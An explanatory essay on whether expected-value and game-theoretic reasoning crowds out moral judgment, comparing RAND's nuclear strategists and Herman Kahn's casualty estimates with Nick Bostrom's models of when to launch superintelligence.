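# Whether decision-theoretic framings of AI risk crowd out moral reasoning about it

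## The dispute over nuclear strategists and what "crowding out" means

From the 1950s on, a small group of American civilians worked out how the United States might fight or avoid a nuclear war. These nuclear strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation in California, built the theory of nuclear deterrence, which is about preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make it not worthwhile. They estimated casualties, assigned probabilities and built mathematical models of conflict. Critics charged that this approach dulled the strategists' moral judgment and pushed moral questions out of nuclear policy. The strategists replied that careful analysis of nuclear war was humane because it aimed to prevent one. People who use the same tools to reason about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar charge.

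RAND began in 1946 as a US Army Air Forces project, under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep civilian scientists who had helped win the Second World War. According to RAND's *Our History*, the project's mathematicians and engineers wanted to develop a science of war, and their first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" within three weeks. RAND separated from Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit funded by the Air Force.

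*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) draws on RAND's archives to describe a long dispute over method in the 1950s between its mathematicians and its social scientists. The mathematicians wanted to model international politics with game theory and economics. The social scientists thought it ludicrous to leave out history, culture, psychology and emotion. The mathematicians' approach became dominant, and the public came to associate RAND with it. In 1961 the folk singer Malvina Reynolds recorded a song about RAND scientists who "play games about going up in flames", and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* followed in 1964.

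The critics had different complaints. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, counts leading game theorists among them, including Oskar Morgenstern, who had co-written the founding book of the subject, and Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician active in peace research (the academic study of what causes war and sustains peace). Scientists who had built the first atomic bomb split over the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Moral philosophers asked whether a government may ever threaten to kill millions of civilians, even if the threat is likely to work. According to Li (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan thought the civilian strategists relied too much on quantitative analysis of a war about which they had very little data, though Li makes an exception for the strategist William Kaufmann. This complaint would hold however seriously the strategists took the deaths involved, so it isn't really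 about moral judgment. Kaplan also charged that RAND's new vocabulary conditioned a generation of political and military leaders to think about the bomb as RAND did, which is closer to a complaint about moral judgment.

Albert Wohlstetter, one of RAND's best-known strategists, conceded that someone who spends years thinking professionally about enormous disasters might become callous, but said that "there is nothing essential or inevitable about such a process" and that the work as a whole was humane. Emery partly agrees, noting that many people at RAND had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War and that few of them took nuclear war lightly. But Emery also warns against taking strategists at their word, and cites the historian Ron Robin, who argues that Wohlstetter was comfortable with destabilising strategies because he never really believed that a Soviet nuclear attack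 was likely. Strategists' statements about their own consciences are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

The question has returned because people who build AI now talk about both the odds of catastrophe and being caught in a race. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Such a figure is called p(doom), a speaker's probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, though speakers differ on what they count as doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers gut feeling. By July 2026, more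 than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this the classic prisoner's dilemma. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same reasoning to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

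Scholars dispute how far the nuclear case is a guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. Opponents of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy and private companies do much of the research. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. The charge against the strategists should be treated the same way, with separate evidence for each case, because a habit of work that dulled judgment in 1960 may or may not do so in 2026.

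### Expected value and game theory

Analyzing a probability of catastrophe requires different mathematics from analyzing a race. Expected value is used to compare options whose results depend on chance. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an official with one rescue team must choose between two plans. Plan A saves 100 people for certain. Plan B has a 60% chance of saving 200 people and a 40% chance of saving nobody. If each life saved counts as 1, Plan A has an expected value of 100 and Plan B has one of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, so Plan B ranks higher.

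The official made several moral decisions before doing any arithmetic: that every life counts the same, that only the number of lives counts, and that it makes no difference that Plan B gambles when a sure rescue was available. A second official might think that saving nobody after passing up a sure rescue is a further wrong as bad as 60 deaths. For this official, Plan B is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (−60) = 96, so Plan A is better. Both officials calculate correctly but disagree about morals, and the formula can be used with either official's values.

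The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field's standard theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The values come from the person choosing. In the entry's worked example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a value of 0 and Cardiff a value of 1, Bangkok's value is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller finds a lottery between those two cities exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's value is 3/4. The number measures how one person ranks three holidays. It can't be compared with another person's 3/4, because one traveller may love Cardiff while another merely dislikes it less than the other two cities.

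This is one reason not to confuse expected value with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian has to add up well-being across people, and the traveller's numbers can't be used for that. Utilitarians facing uncertainty usually maximise expected well-being, so the two often appear together. But an egoist can also maximise expected value, and so can a general who gives no weight to enemy civilians.

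However, the method is not perfectly neutral. An absolute prohibition on killing the innocent is hard to express as a finite number, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any finite number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to the claim that all rational preferences fit the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that share no common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four plausibly arise when the outcome is the end of civilisation.

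While expected value deals with chance, game theory deals with people who are trying to anticipate each other's choices. Its basic device is the payoff table, a grid that gives each player's gain or loss for every combination of choices. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two candidates who divide a fixed number of votes are playing one, and they have nothing to bargain about because no result is better for both of them than another. Both sides can lose a nuclear war, so nuclear conflict is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide.

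The most famous mixed-motive game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, originated at RAND. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Zagare describes a version with two nuclear-armed states, each of which can wait (cooperate) or attack (defect). The numbers are each state's rankings of the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's first.

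| | State B waits | State B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State A waits** | 3, 3 (status quo) | 1, 4 (B wins) |
| **State A attacks** | 4, 1 (A wins) | 2, 2 (war) |

If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by attacking. B is in the same position, so both attack and get 2, though both would prefer 3. Neither can do better by changing only its own move, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect in every round, and the two researchers seem to have valued the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician John Nash commented that play over a hundred rounds shows little about what is rational in a single round.

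The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Player A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to cooperate if B will (4 against 3) and to defect if B will not (2 against 1), so A's choice depends on how far A trusts B. Suppose the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, and let *p* be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating then has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and defecting has 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above one half. The same calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for cooperating and 2 + 2*p* for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Reassurance can therefore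 solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once.

That calculation is valid only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, but Zagare's numbers are just ranks, which can't be averaged. The mean of 2 and 4 is higher than the mean of 0 and 5, but if 5 means only "best", it could be replaced with 10, and then the second mean would be higher. Ranks also don't show how much is at stake, since a 1 can stand for a lost market or a destroyed country.

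The two tables differ only in the order of the 4 and the 3, that is, in whether a player would rather win alone or see both sides hold back. Game theory can't settle that order, because it depends on what the players want. Zagare points out that some people in the Eisenhower years pressed for a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union while Eisenhower saw things differently, and that both could be rational given their preferences. The payoffs don't have to be selfish, either. Two players with generous but different goals can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma as easily as two selfish ones. An analyst who uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to model two governments has already assumed that each would prefer a successful first strike to peace.

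### Three senses of crowding out

The claim that formal methods crowd out moral reasoning can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Crowding out may mean a loss of moral attention, in which people who calculate notice moral considerations less. The best test of this psychological claim would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to work through a decision with or without numbers, then checks whether the group with numbers overlooks victims, promises or rights that the other group notices. Comparing strategists with the general public would be a poor test, since the job may attract callous people. Evidence that people who calculate notice as much as anyone else, or more, would count against the claim. Emery gives a possible example. Jim Lipp at RAND calculated that hydrogen bombs used in Europe would kill nearly two million people in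 the best of circumstances. The idea made Lipp "nearly throw up", and he asked to leave the project. One anecdote can't establish a pattern, but here the calculation seems to have caused the moral reaction. An absence of moral talk is also poor evidence of lost attention, because people are bad at explaining why they made a decision.

Moral objections are excluded from discussion when experts treat them as inexpert or out of place, as Carol Cohn reported after observing defence analysts in the mid-1980s. This exclusion is social, and it can occur among people who still have moral concerns of their own. Good evidence would be minutes, interviews or hiring records showing that people lost standing when they raised a moral objection but not when they made the same point in technical terms. The comparison matters because institutions ignore unwelcome views for many reasons. The Air Force paid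 for RAND's work, and an analyst who urged disarmament might have been ignored whether the argument was moral or technical.

Evidence against exclusion would be moral objections that insiders heard, answered and sometimes acted on. The AI companies offer some evidence for exclusion and some against it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that an all-out race looks absurd to anyone who has taken in how much is at stake, and called for slowdowns, without leaving the job. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week. Choe, in *Sounding an AI Alarm*, quotes Benton saying that safety staff feel "trapped in a race" in which they must either make way for less conscientious people or risk taking part in enormous harm. A resignation like that could mean that nobody would listen, or that colleagues listened and disagreed.

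A moral premise can become hidden when a modeller builds a contested moral choice into the inputs, because the choice then looks technical to readers. This can happen even if the analyst isn't callous and no critic is silenced. The second official's −60 was a choice of this kind. RAND's social scientists made this accusation at the time. In Emery's words, they saw that the mathematicians were "not eliminating judgment, only burying it" in the variables of their game. To prove the charge, a critic has to find the input and show that people dispute it on moral grounds, that changing it changes the answer, and that readers took it for a fact. The charge fails if the modeller states the choice openly and gives the results under rival choices, or if the conclusion holds under all of them. A model may even have an advantage over prose here, since an argument in ordinary language can rest on the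 same premise without stating it.

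## Herman Kahn's estimates of the dead and the objections to them

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, did this kind of arithmetic in public and became the most notorious of the nuclear strategists. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton. It sold 30,000 copies, according to John Wohlstetter in *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books. Wohlstetter is a trustee of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded. Much of *On Thermonuclear War* is about deterrence, but its best-known page is a table titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover.

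| American dead | Economic recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 2 million | 1 year |
| 5 million | 2 years |
| 10 million | 5 years |
| 20 million | 10 years |
| 40 million | 20 years |
| 80 million | 50 years |
| 160 million | 100 years |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row describes a war that kills almost nine in ten of them.

Kahn's estimates drew on a RAND study of civil defence (shelters, evacuation and other ways to protect civilians). About 20 people worked on it for an average of four months each. Kahn explained the method to Congress in June 1959, in hearings printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). The team divided the country into an "A country", the 50 or 100 largest cities, and a "B country", the rest, with well over 100 million people. They reckoned that if an attack completely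 destroyed the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years.

Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. If life after the war were worse than death, it would make no sense to rank the table's rows by the number of dead. Kahn thought the survivors would not envy the dead. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* quotes the book's claim that, with adequate preparations, a nuclear war "would not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants. Kahn told Congress that income per head would probably not fall below the level of the 1930s, except perhaps in the first year. Genetic damage might last a thousand years, but he expected it to add only a fraction to the existing burden of birth defects in any one generation.

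Kahn's reasoning behind the table was that nuclear war is possible, however horrible, and could kill 2 million Americans or 100 million, depending on how each side attacked and how the country had prepared. Whoever decides on those preparations, even if the decision is to make none, has to compare the outcomes, because a person who can't tell 20 million deaths from 40 million has no reason to choose the preparations that lead to 20 million. A sympathetic reviewer for the Hoover Institution took the book's lesson to be that "disasters come in very different sizes".

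Kahn wanted Congress to spend $500 million on civil defence, and thought that some inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives in a war. If war came and the money saved 20 million people, each life saved would cost $25. If the chance of war were only 1%, the expected number saved would be 200,000, at $2,500 each, which is still cheap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same general form of argument in 2026 to ask when to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

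Kahn put only American deaths in the table, leaving out Soviet deaths and deaths in neutral countries. RAND analysts had already estimated Soviet deaths. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes a secret RAND study of 1951–52 in which the economist Charles Hitch and colleagues laid circles of bomb damage over maps of Soviet cities. They found that 55 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the 50 largest cities and kill 35 million people.

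Kahn's table also leaves out how the war began. A war in which 20 million Americans die because the Soviet government attacks without warning belongs in the same row as one in which 20 million die because an American president strikes first in a quarrel over Berlin. Most people would think it matters a great deal whether the president started the war and whether the dead had any say in it, but neither fact changes the number of dead or the recovery time.

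Kahn had considered these matters. In one extract that John Wohlstetter collected, Kahn calls a threat to kill every Soviet citizen in retaliation "far too destructive" and says that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people do not think the quarrel is theirs "but feel it is their world". Kahn was also sometimes explicit about who should bear a harm. He proposed grading food contaminated with radioactive strontium from A to E. According to a review in Christianity Today, he reserved the cleanest food for children and pregnant women, allotted grade D to people over forty and fed grade E to animals. The scheme rests on a moral judgment about age and risk that any reader can see and dispute, whereas the omission of the foreign dead is harder to notice.

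### Newman's review and Kahn's reply

James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in that magazine in 1961. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Newman as accusing Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and of writing "a moral tract on mass murder".

A tract is a piece of advocacy, and Newman seems to have meant that a book about how a nation could survive such a war is in effect an argument that fighting one is permissible. On this reading, he accused Kahn of hiding a moral conclusion inside a technical study. Changing Kahn's figure from ten years to fifteen would not have answered that complaint. Given Newman's profession, a dislike of numbers is also an unlikely explanation for it.

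Kahn (1962) opened a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, with *In Defense of Thinking*, which complained that much of the criticism of the first book was about whether anyone should have written it, not whether it was correct. To critics who spoke of icy rationality, Kahn was tempted to reply, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" His first example of the harm in avoiding a subject was Victorian England, where forced prostitution lasted for years after it had largely ended on the Continent, partly because respectable people could not talk about it. Kahn granted that avoiding a horrible thought is often healthy, since few people could live well while dwelling on their own deaths, but he argued that avoidance "has gone too far" when it brings the danger nearer.

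Kahn thought that many people wanted to believe the existing system must end in total annihilation, because then a moral person would no longer have to hesitate between policies. He wrote that an "intelligent and responsible person" could not pose the problem so simply. This seems right. Officials will choose weapons and shelters whether or not they have compared the results, and if they treat 20 million and 40 million deaths as equally unthinkable, 20 million more people may die. But this is only an argument for comparing outcomes. Someone can agree that 20 million deaths are better than 40 million and still hold that no government may start a war that causes either.

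Kahn also compared the strategist to a surgeon. Nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation, and a surgical textbook doesn't describe a tumour as deplorable. The comparison holds while the strategist is calculating. But a surgeon can be detached at the operating table because the patient has agreed to the operation, which is for the patient's own benefit, and other people have already asked the moral questions. Strategists weigh the lives of people who never agreed to anything, including people on the other side. Kahn insisted that "human and moral factors must always be considered", but a detached analyst needs a stage of the work for considering them.

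In the same passage, Kahn wrote that an analyst would ideally have "a disciplined empathy", but that in fact the mind recoils from probing these problems deeply while being conscious at all times of the human tragedy. This is close to his critics' claim that calculation reduces moral attention. But it is one person's introspection, and RAND's hydrogen bomb study offers evidence for and against it. Hitch came home from the work barely able to say hello, and the strategist Bernard Brodie concluded from the results that a nuclear exchange would be national suicide. Yet Brodie was soon joking in a letter to a general about touring Washington with a show for "Supersuds Soap". Despite their horror at the numbers, Brodie, Hitch and the physicist Ernst Plesset agreed, with hardly any discussion, that the country had to build the bomb, according to American Heritage.

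Kahn has the better argument on secrecy. Some critics conceded that the questions were useful but wanted officials to ask them in private. Kahn replied that laymen have to settle matters on which experts disagree. He added that calling every attempt at detachment callous drives specialists into private discussion and leaves the public less informed. Newman could attack the estimates only because Kahn had published them. Nobody outside the government could have written such a review of the hydrogen bomb study in 1952.

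### Whether the estimates were reliable

A critic can object to the quality of the numbers without thinking it wrong to produce them, and Kahn supplied much of the evidence for that objection. He told Congress that the ten-year estimate for rebuilding the cities was "a calculation which nobody knows how to make", and the team did not know whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic. The team had considered fallout, the loss of the large cities, and the deaths of a third of the population separately, and thought the country could cope with each. They had never examined what would happen if all three came together, as they would in a war.

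Kahn believed "moderately strongly" that such combined effects would not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain they would be very important in a larger one. This especially weakens the estimates at the bottom of the table, because by Kahn's own account the unexamined effects matter most in wars that kill 80 million or 160 million Americans. The table lists "100 years" in the same column as "1 year" with no warning that the first figure is far less reliable.

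The political scientist Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, found that Kahn put the deaths from a "likely" attack anywhere between 2 million and 90 million and hardly ever repeated a figure. Green could see no principle behind the choice of data, so nobody could replicate the analysis. Some of that spread is fair, because Kahn was describing different attacks. Green's main point was that an assumption is still a personal opinion until its author gives a reason to believe it, and that arithmetic makes opinions look like findings. Kahn defended his use of numbers in *On Thermonuclear War*, arguing that people can communicate even intuitive notions accurately only by using them, and that the book says "could", "might" and "about" often enough to show the uncertainty. The first argument is good, because "twenty million" is easier to check and correct than "terrible losses".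 The second is weaker, because the table gives single figures without the cautious words used in the text.

Later research did not bear out Kahn's confidence about recovery. The National Security Archive (2017) reports that officials in the 1960s, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, were still seeking studies of the longer-term effects of nuclear attack on health and the environment. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined several possible attacks in a report excerpted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. It expected the economy to recover in the long run after an attack on military targets alone, though replacing the dead would take decades. It could not say whether the economy would recover at all after a large attack on military and economic targets, because that would depend on how many people and resources were left and whether the survivors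 could organise themselves. A Cato Institute analysis argued that the true damage of nuclear war to society "has been greatly understated".

Kahn was right that nuclear wars could differ enormously, but he had little basis for saying how long recovery from the worst of them would take. Better research could improve his recovery estimates or replace them with wide ranges, but Newman would have objected even to accurate figures.

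### Whether planning to survive makes war more likely

Another worry is that leaders who expect the country to survive a nuclear war may take more risks of starting one. The strategists' own documents give this some support. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) named two possible benefits of civil defence: a reasonable chance of surviving an attack, and more American "freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy. Kahn told Congress that even a modest programme would make a strong foreign policy "more rational" by lowering the immediate risks. He also conceded that an aggressor with good shelters could contemplate accepting a heavier retaliatory strike, and that civil defence conflicted to that extent with some aims of disarmament.

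Kahn nevertheless thought that preparations would help to prevent war. If the Soviet Union believed that the United States would never accept a retaliatory blow, it could press ahead in Berlin or attack Western Europe, and the crisis might get out of control. A country that could evacuate its cities would make more believable threats, so it would face fewer provocations. In a 1960 article Kahn wrote that the United States needed an "alternative to peace", and called unease about a capability for starting and fighting wars "close to irresponsible". This goes much further than saying that people should compare disasters, because someone could accept every row of the table and still think that such a capability would make war more likely.

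To agree on whether shelters reduce expected deaths, the two sides would have to settle how much shelters change the probability of war and how much they reduce deaths if war occurs. Let *p* be the probability of war without shelters and *q* the probability with them, and let *D* be the deaths in a war without shelters and *d* the deaths with them. Shelters reduce expected deaths if *q* × *d* is less than *p* × *D*, that is, if *q*/*p* is less than *D*/*d*. If shelters cut American deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million, they save lives on average as long as they less than double the chance of war.

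But American shelters don't protect Soviet civilians. Suppose 35 million of them die in the war with or without the shelters, which was RAND's 1952 figure for the destruction of the 50 largest Soviet cities. Shelters then reduce total deaths from 75 million to 55 million, so they save lives on average only if they raise the chance of war by less than about 36%. Suppose, for illustration, that they raise it from 10% to 15%. Expected American deaths fall from 4 million to 3 million, but expected deaths in both countries rise from 7.5 million to 8.25 million. Leaving out the enemy dead is therefore a moral premise that can change whether the programme seems worthwhile, though Kahn could have exposed it by adding a column for Soviet deaths. A table of casualties could not settle the other half of the dispute, which is whether shelters would make war more or less likely.

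### What the estimates changed in policy

Kahn had access to government as an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal civil defence office, but his influence is harder to show. President Kennedy asked Congress for a revitalised civil defence programme on May 25, 1961, as Vicars recounts. The request came a year after Kahn's book, but that timing is weak evidence that the book caused it.

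According to a reviewer for Barnes & Noble, the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi hints in *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) that Kahn's vision of civil defence, with 200 million underground shelters, may have helped convince President Eisenhower that American society could not survive a nuclear war. Kahn offered the plans as proof that preparation was possible, but their scale may have persuaded Eisenhower that it was hopeless. The Washington Examiner notes that Ghamari-Tabrizi shares the critics' view that the plans were far-fetched.

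McNamara's experience is better evidence of how the public received such comparisons. Shapley (2013), in *Promise and Power*, recounts that McNamara had been saying publicly that 25 million Americans would die if both sides avoided each other's cities, compared with 75 million in an all-out attack, and that 25 million was "preferable". Few people could deny this if forced to choose. But crises over Berlin and Cuba had given the public a vivid sense of what nuclear war would mean, and although McNamara never said "only 25 million", listeners could infer it. Shapley judges that it had become politically unwise for a defence secretary to talk this way. The figures made the public's moral objections louder, though officials could still use them in private.

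## Expected-value models of when to build superintelligence

Kahn calculated how to limit the harm from a war that might come anyway, whereas the builders of superintelligence would create the danger themselves in the hope of an enormous benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much danger that benefit could justify. The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades. He thinks risky surgery for a fatal illness is a better comparison for building superintelligence than Russian roulette, which some writers use.

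The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means it counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count the value of lives that might come to exist.

### The go/no-go calculation

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

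Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the condition is (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and *x* has to be below about 33%.

The general version allows for different death rates and for life getting better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. If a risk stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that risk. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁, so launching is better if

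*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after success were twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. In the paper's later models, each extra year therefore counts for a little less than the one before, based on a typical estimate from health economics. That estimate lowers the threshold for the go/no-go choice only to about 93%.

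Discounting makes a much bigger difference. Suppose people care 3% less about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it. The 1,400-year life then has a discounted value of about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. How much to value later years of life is partly a moral question, but in the formula the answer is a number that looks like an interest rate.

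### How long to wait

Besides launching superintelligence now or never, people could launch it later, when safety research might have made it less dangerous. Bostrom's next model starts with some risk of catastrophe and assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and to 16.2% after two. But people who die during the delay can't benefit from the launch.

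The best moment to launch is when the gain from another year's safety work no longer exceeds the loss from another year's deaths. In the model that happens when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, this comes to about 19%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait about 8 months and then launch, accepting a 19% chance that everyone dies. Someone who starts with 5% should launch immediately.

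An early launch is best when safety progress is very slow or very fast, and long waits make sense only at rates in between. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile. If it falls by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is enough.

The table shows how the best date changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The figures come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong.

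| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years count for less and less | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

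The advice in the last column changes from launching now to waiting a generation and back again, although the danger and the rate of safety progress are the same in every row. The changes come from different judgments about what makes a life good and how much the future matters.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, such a system is five years away. The risk falls by 10% a year until it is built, then at an annual rate of 70% for a few months and 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before deployment is less than four months. If the developers could also build the system sooner, they would do best to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. This is the reasoning behind the paper's motto, "swift to harbor,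 slow to berth".

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because good test results make an earlier launch worthwhile.

The model's uniform death rate is a factual simplification that matters as much as any of these refinements. Everyone has a 2.5% risk of death each year, because that produces an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people have several fairly safe decades ahead of them followed by more dangerous ones, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than in the model. With 0.75% in the formula, the risk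 at which to launch drops from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a 20% starting risk grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, someone who shares all of Bostrom's values could want to wait several years longer.

### Priority for the worse off

So far every year of life has counted equally, whoever gets it. Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and many of them can't wait ten years for better odds. The paper gives no figures for this effect.

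The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer is no great gain. On that view, the young are the worst off because they could lose the rest of their seventy years in a failed launch, so the best launch date moves significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people don't seem to hold it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

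The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left. It doesn't settle what is fair, because someone could accept the finding and still think a child has a stronger claim to more years than an 85-year-old does. Bostrom answers a related claim with an example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old merely for having lived less. But both would die at the same age without the drug, so the example doesn't apply to the 85-year-old, who has already lived far longer than the child can be sure of living.

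### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied expected-value reasoning to a much larger population. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because any delay that people could cause would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

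If civilisation could last a billion years and each year is about equally valuable, an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom similarly argued that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That claim requires at least 10¹⁶ future lives, since one millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸.

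The two views can imply very different waiting times from the same facts. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under the person-affecting model is 8 months. Under an impersonal calculation that values every year of a billion-year future equally, the best wait is about 160 years, provided that safety work keeps up its pace and nothing else endangers humanity. If something else had a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, the best wait would fall to about 29 years, which is still more than forty times as long as 8 months.

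A person can want a longer wait without fully adopting the impersonal view. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. They would then wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and their life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

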